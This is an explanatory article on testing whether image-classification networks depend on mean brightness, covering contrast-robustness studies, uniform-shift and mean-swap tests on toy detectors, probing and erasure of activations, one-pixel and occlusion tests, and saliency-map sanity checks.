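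Brightness augmentation is also wrong when the correct label depends on brightness. Brightening one of Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's disc images by 50 can change its correct label, and training on the brightened copy with the old label would then teach the network a mistake.

### Contrast is a separate problem

Even a network of perfect edge detectors could tell a sunny day from a cloudy one, because clouds lower contrast as well as brightness. Networks differ in how much changes in contrast affect them.

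Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at eleven levels of contrast. Inception-V3 and three versions of VGG largely kept their accuracy down to 40 per cent contrast, and Inception-V3 did so down to 15 per cent. The accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets fell quickly as contrast decreased. GoogLeNet was more accurate than VGG-16 at full contrast but much less accurate at 40 per cent.

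The four tolerant networks all had more than one convolutional layer before their first max-pooling layer, and the other four had only one. To look for a mechanism, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner recorded which filter responded most strongly at each position and how often that filter stayed the same when the contrast changed. In Inception-V3, it stayed the same 94 per cent of the time in the first layer, 61 per cent in the third, the last before pooling, and 98 per cent in the fifth. They suggest that the layer before pooling keeps the variation in contrast from reaching later layers.

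This is possible, but comparing eight networks that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The method also changed mean brightness along with contrast, because it mixed each photograph with medium grey, which pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, an image with a mean of 0.3 has a mean of 0.4 at half contrast. Filters with different kernel sums respond differently to that change, so some of the switching between filters could come from brightness.

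*Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) tested AlexNet on photographs of flowers with random noise added to individual pixels or to the whole image. Changing each pixel's intensity separately, with a standard deviation of 16 on a scale of 255, cut accuracy from 87 to 43.6 per cent. Shifting the hue of all pixels by the same amount had little effect. Pixel noise creates false edges everywhere, and edge filters detect them. The hue shift left intensity unchanged, so its small effect does not show whether the network relies on mean intensity.

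### Brightness and contrast in recent networks

Recent evidence comes mostly from foundation models, large networks used for many tasks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, and Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels. The table shows the accuracy of the classifiers they built on the largest CLIP and DINOv2 transformers.

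| Model and test images | Original images | Changed brightness | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| CLIP, photographs of food | 92.0% | 88.4% | 90.9% |
| DINOv2, photographs of food | 94.1% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

The losses are small compared with the 9.4 percentage points that CLIP lost on ImageNet under a blur like frosted glass. However, Liu and colleagues changed brightness by altering each pixel's "value" in a colour system that separates it from hue and saturation. This changes the differences between pixels instead of shifting them all equally, so the effect of the mean can't be isolated from these figures.

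They also measured how far the embeddings moved when an image changed. CLIP's transformers were more stable than its convolutional networks of similar size under all nine kinds of change, including brightness and contrast. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

More extreme changes in colour and contrast reduce accuracy more. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a method that corrects an image before CLIP classifies it. Correcting shifted colours improved accuracy by 9.9 per cent and correcting contrast improved it by 4.1 per cent, with gains of up to 15 and 12 per cent for the most extreme changes. CLIP was therefore not already invariant to colour and contrast.

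Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, tested the image encoders of 45 models with striped patterns like those used to study human vision. Many models responded less to broad stripes than to narrower ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that these models may have become partly invariant to slow changes in illumination. But the broadest pattern had about two cycles across the image, and the experiment compared each pattern with a plain image of the same mean intensity, so it did not test the response to mean intensity.

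Cai and colleagues also varied the brightness of the whole scene and measured how well the models detected a faint pattern in it. All the models became less sensitive in dim images, and their sensitivity fell faster than that of human observers. The researchers think this may be because the training photographs were mostly well exposed and had little detail in dark areas. Brightness can therefore affect these models indirectly, by changing how strongly they respond to patterns in an image.

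## How do you test whether a network depends on the mean?

A network that can measure mean intensity may not do so, and you can rarely tell from its filters alone. Changing the mean of the input images and recording what happens to the output is more direct. The first of the six tests below uses only the images and their labels, and the other five run the network on edited or artificial images.

### Four detectors with known rules

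We can learn what each test can and cannot reveal by trying it on detectors whose rules we already know. Our example uses an invented collection with two kinds of four-pixel image.

| Class | Top row | Bottom row | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (bright left half) | 180, 100 | 180, 100 | 140 |
| Top (bright top half) | 140, 140 | 100, 100 | 120 |

Four detectors classify this collection, each with its own score.

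| Detector | Score | Answers "left" if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the four pixels | above 130 |
| Histogram | Number of pixels brighter than 160 | above 0 |
| Edge | Size of the left–right differences minus size of the top–bottom differences | above 0 |
| Template | Top-left − top-right + 2 × bottom-left | above 320 |

The template's weights are the difference between the two class mean images, which is 40, −40, 80 and 0, divided by 40. The template scores a left image at 440 and a top image at 200. All four detectors label every image correctly, so ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish them.

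### 1. Predict the label from the mean alone

One test is to fit a rule that predicts the label from an image's mean, then measure the rule's accuracy on held-out images. A flexible rule is best, such as dividing the range of means into 20 bins and predicting the most common class in each. This test does not edit the images or involve the network. If the rule is more accurate than always guessing the largest class, the mean is predictive, and a network could have improved its accuracy by learning to use it.

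A network can rely on the mean even when the mean alone predicts the label no better than chance. Suppose dogs face left in bright photographs and right in dark ones, while cats do the opposite. Neither brightness nor direction alone predicts the label, but together they determine it, and a network that combines them relies heavily on the mean.

### 2. Add the same amount to every pixel

One test is to add a constant c to every pixel, for example from −50 to 50 in steps of 10, which changes the mean but keeps every difference between pixels. For each c, you record all the logits and note whether the prediction changes. You then compare the differences between logits, because raising every logit equally doesn't change the prediction. If these differences change with c, the network is sensitive to the mean, and if the prediction changes too, the sensitivity is large enough to affect the answer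 for that image.

For very small shifts, the gradient gives the result without any editing. If f is a logit or a difference between two logits, its slope at c = 0 is

d f(x + c·**1**)/dc = ∂f/∂x₁ + ∂f/∂x₂ + … + ∂f/∂x_N.

Each term on the right is the rate at which f changes with one pixel, and these effects add up when all the pixels rise together. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives all N terms in one pass. The slope is 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the mean detector and 1 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 2 for the template matcher. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so a gradient saliency map can show that every pixel strongly affects f even when the slope is zero.

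The gradient sum also appears in Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves from low spatial frequency (broad) to high (fine). Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of a network's gradient gives its gradient with respect to those waves. The entry for frequency zero is the gradient sum divided by √N. Their sensitivity measure omits this entry, so their published profiles do not show how networks respond to the mean.

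A slope describes only small changes. The histogram detector has a slope of zero, but darkening a left image by 30 lowers its brightest pixels to 150 and changes the answer to "top". The template matcher has a slope of 2, but the same shift lowers its score only from 440 to 380, which is still above 320. Slopes can also be positive for some images and negative for others, so it helps to report the average of their absolute values as well as the ordinary average.

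### 3. Give every image the same mean

You can remove the mean's information about the label by subtracting each image's own mean from its pixels and adding a common value M, such as the average mean of the collection. The remainder stays the same. Test 2 doesn't remove this information because it shifts every image by the same amount, which preserves the differences between their means.

If accuracy drops, the network needed the original means to classify some of the images. The test is worth repeating with several values of M, because a network may work poorly on dark images even if it does not use brightness to identify the class. If accuracy does not change, the network can do without the mean on these images, but it does not necessarily ignore the mean, as the template matcher illustrates.

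### 4. Give one class the mean of another

A researcher can give each dog photograph the mean of a cat photograph, and each cat photograph the mean of a dog photograph, while keeping what is left of each image after subtracting its own mean. The test is how often the network then gives the label of the class that supplied the mean. Belrose and colleagues score images this way when they use optimal transport, a method that gives one class the statistics of another while changing the images as little as possible. With ten classes, they expect an ineffective edit to score well below 10 per cent, because the network will still confidently recognise the original class.

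A prediction that follows the new mean is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the tester knows in advance which wrong answer to expect. Both directions need testing, since a detector can seem to follow the mean in one direction without depending on it. The histogram detector answers "top" for a left image with a mean of 120, whose brightest pixels are now 160. But it also answers "top" for a top image with a mean of 140, when a detector that followed the mean would answer "left".

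### 5. Permute the pixels

One test is to shuffle each image's pixels at random, using a different arrangement for each image. This keeps the whole histogram, including the mean and variance, but destroys edges, textures and shapes. If the network still classifies the shuffled images more accurately than chance, it can use pixel values alone to get some answers right. The test doesn't show whether the network relies on the mean or on some other property of the histogram.

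Over all possible arrangements of the pixels, the edge detector classifies 50 per cent of the four-pixel images correctly and the template matcher 67 per cent. The template matcher does better than chance partly because its weights add up to 2, so its average score over all arrangements is twice the image's mean.

Shuffling larger patches is a milder edit that also preserves the mean. Burgert and colleagues checked what it removes by cutting 800 ImageNet photographs into 6-by-6 grids and shuffling the pieces. Their two measures of texture did not change, but the edges' similarity to those in the original fell to about a fifth.

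### 6. Show constant grey images

One test is to make 256 images, each filled with a single grey level from 0 to 255, and plot the network's logits against the grey level. The images differ only in brightness, so if the prediction changes along the scale, the network can respond to brightness when an image contains no other information. Brightness may still have no effect on its predictions for photographs.

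Two technical details can distort the result. Zero padding can make even a network of edge filters respond to the grey level. If the network standardises each image, its output also depends on how the software handles a standard deviation of zero, which is what a uniform grey image has.

### How the four detectors respond

Shifts in the table are 30 levels darker for left images and 30 brighter for top images.

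| Test | Mean | Histogram | Edge | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy of a rule using only the mean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Slope at zero shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Predictions after a shift of 30 | All change | All change | None change | None change |
| 3. Accuracy with every mean at 130 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. Predictions that follow a swapped mean | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
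| 5. Accuracy with permuted pixels | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 6. Grey levels that give "left" | Above 130 | Above 160 | None | Above 160 |

Only the mean detector loses accuracy in test 3, and only the mean detector follows the swapped means in both directions. A trained network will usually give less clear results, because it can combine all four kinds of rule. The histogram detector also changes its predictions in test 2, so changed predictions after a shift are weaker evidence for a mean detector than the results of tests 3 and 4 together.

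### Controls for the size and kind of change

Some networks are sensitive to almost any disturbance. One can check for this by comparing the uniform shift with a pattern of equal size that does not change the mean, such as one that adds 30 to half the pixels and subtracts 30 from the other half. If both edits change the same number of predictions, the shift is not evidence of a special response to the mean. In the four-pixel example, adding 30 to two opposite corners and subtracting 30 from the other two changes one of a top image's 140s to 170. The mean is still 120, so the mean detector's output does not change, but the histogram detector now outputs "left".

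How harmful a brightness shift looks depends on the pattern it is compared with. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of equal size and different frequencies to images and measured the error rate for each frequency. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the zero-frequency wave raised or lowered each whole colour channel by about 32 levels out of 255. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so a shift would have looked harmless compared with a fine pattern.

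Networks trained on noisy images, or on images altered to fool them, coped much better than the ordinary network with fine patterns but less well with the broadest ones. When Yin and colleagues used random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. This noise contained broad gradients as well as flat shifts, so the result does not isolate the mean, but it does show that a network can become more robust in general while becoming more sensitive to gradual changes in brightness across an image.

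Clipping is another source of error. If a shift pushes pixels past 0 or 255, software usually sets them to the limit, so the mean moves less than intended and bright areas lose detail. Belrose and colleagues give an algorithm for the smallest change that moves a set of values to a chosen mean while keeping them within the permitted range. For example, pixels of 240, 200, 100 and 60 have a mean of 150. Raising it to 180 would require adding 30 to each, which would take the first to 270. The algorithm instead sets the first to 255 and adds 35 to each of the others. The result is 255, 235, 135 and 95, which has the right mean but smaller differences between the brightest pixel and the rest, so it isn't a pure test of the mean. Smaller shifts, or images with enough room at both ends of the scale, avoid this problem.

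Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the mean, while multiplying every pixel also changes contrast. For example, two pixels of 50 and 150 have a mean of 100. Adding 20 gives 70 and 170, and multiplying by 1.2 gives 60 and 180. Both raise the mean to 120, but multiplying also widens the difference between the pixels from 100 to 120. The slope for multiplication is x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_N·∂f/∂x_N, which can be large even if the gradient sum is zero. Many "brightness" functions in image software multiply, so a network's response to them may come from contrast. Multiplying only the remainder r and keeping m fixed changes contrast alone.

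Brightness and contrast can also interact, for example if a network uses brightness only when edges are faint. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, apply several edits at once and divide the variance of each activation among them, using Sobol indices and Shapley values. Suppose a score is 2b + b·k, where b is brightness, k is contrast, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is 5, of which brightness alone accounts for 4 and the combination for 1. The Sobol index for brightness alone is therefore 80 per cent. Shapley values split the joint part equally, so brightness gets 90 per cent and contrast 10. Testing contrast only at average brightness would have missed its effect, because b is then 0 and so is b·k.

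### Are the edited images just too strange?

The main objection to these tests is that a network can fail on an edited image because the image is unlike any it trained on. A permuted photograph looks like dense noise, which most networks have never trained on, so a loss of accuracy could come from the unfamiliar noise as well as from the missing shapes. The objection is weaker for a dog photograph made ten levels brighter, since the collection probably contains other photographs that bright.

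Test 4 avoids much of this problem. Unfamiliarity might make a network inaccurate, but it does not explain why dog images with cat means are labeled "cat" and cat images with dog means are labeled "dog". Keeping the new means within the collection's usual range reduces the problem further. However, a dog may still look unnatural at a brightness that is normal for a cat, for instance if the collection's cats are all indoors.

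A common reply to the objection is to apply the same edit to the training images, train a new network on them, and test it on edited images. The edited images are then no longer unfamiliar, and high accuracy shows that they still contain enough information to predict the label.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy trained separate networks on their disc images with the pixels permuted, so that the networks could not find the disc by its shape. The large network reached 97.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.2 per cent for one trained on the original images, and the small network reached 84.5 per cent, compared with 91.7. Both networks, especially the large one, could therefore largely recover the label without recognisable discs. But the networks trained on the original images may still have used the discs' shape.

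In a similar example from Yin and colleagues, networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs reduced to blurred blobs of colour were more than 30 per cent accurate. Other networks reached 50 per cent on images that kept only very fine detail, which people can hardly see. A network trained on the full photographs could use either kind of information, and neither figure shows which it uses.

Retraining therefore shows what information is available, but not what the first network used. For example, the mean detector's accuracy falls to 50 per cent when every image has a mean of 130. A new network trained on those images could learn the edges and get every answer right, but the first detector would still have relied entirely on the mean. A high score after retraining does not show whether the first network failed because it relied on the removed cue or because the images were unfamiliar.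 To find out, we have to test the original network with swapped means and control patterns.

### Reading the mean from a network's activations

Linear probes look for mean intensity inside the network. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To apply it to the mean, run many images through the network and record the activations h₁ to h_k of one layer. Then fit the weights and the constant in

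m̂ = w₁h₁ + … + w_k·h_k + b

so that m̂ is as close as possible to each image's true mean. If the probe is also accurate on new images, the layer contains mean intensity in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

A probe can easily recover mean intensity. With every weight equal to 1/N, it computes the mean exactly from the raw pixels, and layers with random filters may preserve much of that information, so comparison with an untrained copy of the network is essential. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, recommends this baseline and a control task in which the probe learns randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its success on mean intensity may reflect its own flexibility more than the contents of the layer.

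An accurate probe may also be measuring something that merely correlates with the mean, such as the amount of sky. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) showed this problem in language models by training probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service. In the training reviews, good service usually went with good food. The most accurate probes in one model did not differ significantly in accuracy, but changing only the comments about food moved their service scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Training on reviews without this correlation reduced the shift to 28 per cent or less.

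The equivalent check is easier on images, which Klein did not study, because we can change an image's mean exactly. If a probe measures mean intensity, its output should rise by 20 when every pixel rises by 20 and stay the same when only the remainder changes. Fitting the probe to images with randomly swapped means removes the link between the mean and sky before the probe can learn it.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can recover it, and how complex a probe must be to recover it. A more flexible probe may succeed, but then it is harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the quantity.

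### Removing the mean from the activations

Even a perfect reading does not prove that later layers use the mean. To find out, we have to remove or alter it in the activations and measure the output. Amnesic probing does this by deleting the direction that the probe found. If **h** is the list of activations and **w** the list of probe weights, the edited activations are

**h′** = **h** − (**h**·**w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**.

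*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the removed information mattered. It adds that unchanged performance proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, disputes the first of these readings too. Suppose one activation equals the mean, m, and another equals m + s, where s measures contrast and is uncorrelated with m. The best probe for m uses only the first activation. Deleting the probe's direction sets that activation to zero but leaves the second intact, so a new probe can still recover much of the mean from the layer.

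In small sequence models, Jiang found that new probes recovered the original accuracy after a deletion of this kind. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until linear probes failed or the procedure reached a limit, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the larger set reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 4 per cent. The models needed information that had seemed unimportant when only one direction was deleted. On a third task, however, the procedure deleted 100 of the layer's 128 directions, and deleting that many random directions also did serious damage.

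*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated deletions with a single calculation that prevents any linear probe from recovering the quantity. For one number such as mean intensity, it subtracts from each activation the part that varies in proportion to the probe's output. In the example with m and m + s, this removes the mean but keeps the contrast, leaving a constant in the first activation and a constant plus s in the second.

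Linear erasure can miss information about the mean that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose the images have means of 50, 100 and 150 in equal numbers, and one activation equals the mean's distance from 100. Its values, 50, 0 and 50, are uncorrelated with the mean, so linear erasure doesn't change them. A later layer could still use them to identify the images with a mean of 100. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore checks its erasures with several kinds of nonlinear probe, since one kind may miss information that another detects.

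An erasure must also leave other information intact. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls this "selectivity" and uses "completeness" to mean full removal of the target. It measures both with separate validation probes. For mean intensity, those probes should check that the mean has been removed and that information about contrast and edges remains.

Changing the mean often disturbs the network less than erasing it does. In activation patching, we run a photograph and a brightened copy through the network, then replace the component of the original's activations along the probe's direction with the same component from the copy. If the output moves towards the brightened copy's output, the network uses information in that component. The result applies only to the layer and direction we chose.

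Information can matter most in a different layer from the one where a probe detects it best. In the language model BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information had its main effect in layer 11, although linear probes detected it best in earlier layers. Jiang found a similar mismatch in every pretrained model tested.

Editing the input gives better evidence of whether a network relies on mean intensity than editing its activations does. Test 3 removes exactly the mean, whereas an activation edit may leave some information about the mean, remove other information too, or produce activations unlike any the later layers have received. Once tests 3 and 4 have shown that the mean matters, probes and erasure become more useful for finding where in the network the information is stored.

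## What do small local changes reveal that a brightness test does not?

A uniform shift changes every pixel at once, so it can't show whether a network treats all pixels alike. A network that measured only mean intensity would have to treat them alike. If its output is F(m) for some function F, the output changes with each pixel at the rate

∂f/∂xᵢ = F′(m) / N,

which is the same for all N pixels. Brightening a pixel in the corner has exactly the same effect as brightening one in the middle of the object.

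Turning one pixel from black to white raises the mean by only 255/784, or 0.33 grey levels, in a 28 by 28 image, and by 0.005 in a 224 by 224 image. A classifier that uses only the mean can change its answer after such an edit only if the image was already that close to a threshold, and the same edit to any other black pixel would have changed it too. If the classifier responds strongly to an edit at one pixel or patch but not to the same edit elsewhere, it is not using only the mean.

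Testing small local changes does not rule out that a network uses mean brightness among other cues. For example, a score might rise by 1.05 for each level added to any of 392 pixels and fall by 0.95 for each level added to any of the other 392. Raising one pixel by 10 levels would then move the score up or down by about 10. Adding 10 levels to all 784 pixels would raise it by 392, a strong response to brightness that no single-pixel edit would suggest.

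In real convolutional networks, the gradient would also be only roughly equal across pixels. A padded 3-by-3 averaging filter covers an interior pixel nine times but a corner pixel only four times. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, it covers some interior pixels four times and others only once or twice, which creates a regular grid pattern in the gradient.

### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for single-pixel edits that would change a network's answer. Each candidate edit was a set of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search started with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combined the candidates' numbers to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaced an old one if it worked better. This method, called differential evolution,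 needs only the network's output probabilities.

The table shows how often one pixel was enough to change the answer on the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Original images, search | Altered images, search | Altered images, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.6% | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 35.2% | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 31.4% | 63.5% | 15.6% |

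The altered images come from a version of the dataset on the competition site Kaggle, which contains blurred and rotated photographs and some with bad pixels. Su and colleagues included altered images that the networks had already misclassified, but used only correctly classified images from the original dataset, so the first column is the better guide. On larger ImageNet photographs, altering one pixel changed AlexNet's classification for 16 per cent of 150 images.

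Mean intensity cannot explain these rates. Changing one pixel moves the mean of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.25 levels. A network could sort images into ten classes by brightness alone, using nine thresholds. If the image means were spread evenly between 50 and 200, a one-pixel change could alter the class of only about 3 per cent of the images, those within 0.25 levels of a threshold.

The results are evidence of little more than local sensitivity. Edge filters respond strongly to a single bright dot on a dark background because the contrast is extreme, but that does not mean the network used that pixel in the original photograph. The success rate also depends on how close an image already was to another class. Su and colleagues could often change a network's classification from cat to dog, but rarely from cat to car. Their networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the percentages should not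 be applied to current models.

### Covering part of the image

An occlusion test covers one part of an image, records the change in the score, and repeats this across the image to build a heatmap. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a network was locating the object or using its surroundings. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions black patches instead, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes patches of random pixel values.

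The tank story prompted Henderson and Rothe to build an occlusion tool, *Picasso* (2017), which they tried on a photograph of a tank. The network still classified the image as a tank when they covered parts of the sky, but its confidence fell sharply when they covered parts of the treads. A second heatmap was brightest around the tank, which they considered a good sign that the network was using tank-like features.

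However, a black or grey patch also changes the mean pixel value, m. Suppose a photograph shows a dark tank with pixel values of 40, trees of 120 and sky of 200. A hypothetical detector computes the score 130 − m and answers "tank" when the score is positive, so it uses only the darkness of the photograph. The table shows how its score changes when a patch covers 5 per cent of the image.

| Fill | Patch over the tank | Patch over the trees | Patch over the sky |
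|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | +2 | +6 | +10 |
| Grey (120) | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| The patch's own average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the grey fill, the score falls only when the patch covers the tank. The heatmap would therefore highlight the tank, even though the detector measures only brightness. Covering the sky would leave the answer at "tank", as in Henderson and Rothe's test. Their network had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, so it can't have worked by brightness alone, but the heatmap doesn't show this.

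Filling a patch with its own average value removes the detail inside it but keeps the image's mean, so the score of a pure mean detector stays the same wherever the patch is. Shuffling the pixels within the patch also keeps the whole histogram. If the score still changes, the network is responding to something other than the mean. The patch's new outline could be the cause, so it helps to compare patches of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

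*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of classifiers for mammograms, uses a similar control. It fills in a lesion from the surrounding tissue and measures the drop in the classifier's score. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. Filling in a lesion barely changes the breast's mean brightness. If the lesion covers 1.3 per cent of the breast, the median in the audit, and is 40 levels brighter than its surroundings, removing it lowers the mean by about 0.5 levels.

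### Keeping only a few pixels

Another test is to remove almost all of an image and check whether the classifier still gives the same answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for "sufficient input subsets", minimal sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a chosen level when every other pixel is masked. They tested the effect of masking each remaining pixel, masked the one that reduced the confidence least, and repeated. ImageNet photographs have too many pixels for this, so for those they used gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

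The CIFAR-10 experiment kept 5 per cent of each image's pixels, about 51 of 1,024. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Whole images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on chosen 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
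| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people who looked at the chosen pixels recognised only 19 per cent of the images. Carter and colleagues say that a network "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

Masked pixels took the dataset's average value, so the edited images all had nearly the same mean. If that average is 120 and the 5 per cent of pixels kept in an image average 180, the image's mean is 0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 120, or 123. If the kept pixels average 60, the mean is 117. A classifier that used only the mean would give almost all these images the same label, so the high accuracy on the chosen pixels shows that the model uses something else as well. The 10 per cent accuracy on random pixels is little evidence about brightness, because masking makes the differences between means twenty times smaller and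 also makes the images look very strange.

New networks that learned from the chosen pixels classified new images accurately, so Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels are real statistical patterns in the data. That may be too strong, because the procedure picked the pixels, in both training and test images, to support the first network's answer. A new network could therefore have learned to infer that answer from which pixels were chosen, even if the same pixels would be little help in classifying an ordinary photograph. The chosen pixels also transferred badly between existing networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8 per cent on them.

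On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9 per cent of the pixels on average to reach 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were often near the border of the photograph, and for traffic lights and street signs they were in the sky. Sky pixels carry colour and brightness, so the network may well use local brightness in some pictures. A test that shifts every pixel equally can't distinguish this from using the mean brightness of the whole image.

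### Moving the image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, also report "one pixel" changes, but they moved or resized the whole image by one pixel instead of editing one pixel's value. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, then moved the square one pixel diagonally.
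- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colours from the nearby image.
- They kept the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

The network's prediction changed for up to 30 per cent of the photographs. With ordinary square crops, which resemble the training images, it changed for about 5 to 14 per cent, depending on the network. People could not see the difference between the two versions in any of the four tests.

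Moving a photograph across a black background only rearranges the pixels. The mean and histogram stay exactly the same, so a network that used only global image statistics would never change its answer. The other edits change the mean slightly. For example, enlarging a photograph with a mean of 120 from 100 to 101 pixels on a side raises the mean of the full 224-by-224 image by about 0.5 levels.

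The main cause is subsampling. Many layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time, so a filter that responds only when an ear is exactly in its centre may respond in one version of the image and not in the other. Averaging over all positions doesn't restore the missing response. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and one-pixel movements never changed its answers.

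Blurring before subsampling helps less than one might expect. For example, a row of seven values might be all 0 except for a 1 in the fourth place. Blurring turns it into 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0. Keeping every second value then leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 starting from the first value, or 1, 6, 1 starting from the second. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer discards everything below 5, the first total becomes 0 and the second becomes 6.

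Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted crops taught the networks to ignore small shifts only in photographs like those in the training set. Almost no answers changed for the most typical photographs, but nearly 30 per cent changed for the least typical. An edit can therefore change a network's answer mainly because the photograph is unusual, which is a reason to measure brightness sensitivity separately on typical and unusual photographs. The subtitle of *Lost in Translation* (2024), "Modern Neural Networks Still Struggle With Small Realistic Image Transformations", suggests that newer networks still have this weakness.

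### Why saliency maps often show edges

A saliency map usually takes only one gradient calculation, which is much quicker than covering patches one by one. But some saliency methods produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their gradients, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM did not. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed only partly. They still showed the outline of a bird when much of the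 network was random, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched the original.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

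A network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions shows where the edges come from. The gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉,

where each a is 1 if the ReLU lets the corresponding response through and 0 if it blocks it. In a smooth region, all nine responses usually have the same sign. The gradient there is either zero or the sum of all nine weights, which is the kernel sum. At an edge, some responses pass and others do not, so the gradient takes other values and the edge appears in the map.

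The same formula gives a flat map for a mean detector. An averaging filter has only positive responses, so every a is 1 and the gradient at every interior pixel equals the kernel sum. A plain gradient map could therefore reveal a pure mean detector, as long as the plotting software does not stretch tiny differences at the border to full contrast.

### A shift that changes the map but not the answer

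Other saliency methods can change their maps when the network's behaviour has not changed at all. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that received the same images in different number formats. One format ran from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, so every pixel differed by a constant c = −1. In the first network, a unit in the first layer computes

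z = w₁x₁ + … + w_N·x_N + b.

With shifted pixels, the weighted sum grows by c·S, where S is the sum of the unit's weights. The second network has the same weights but uses the bias b − c·S, so

z′ = w₁(x₁ + c) + … + w_N(x_N + c) + b − c·S = z.

The first layer's output is identical, and so is everything after it. The uniform-shift test, by contrast, brightens the images without changing the network. The cancellation is exact in the fully connected network that Kindermans and colleagues used for handwritten digits. That network was 98.3 per cent accurate in both formats. In a convolutional network with zero padding, the padding would also have to shift by c.

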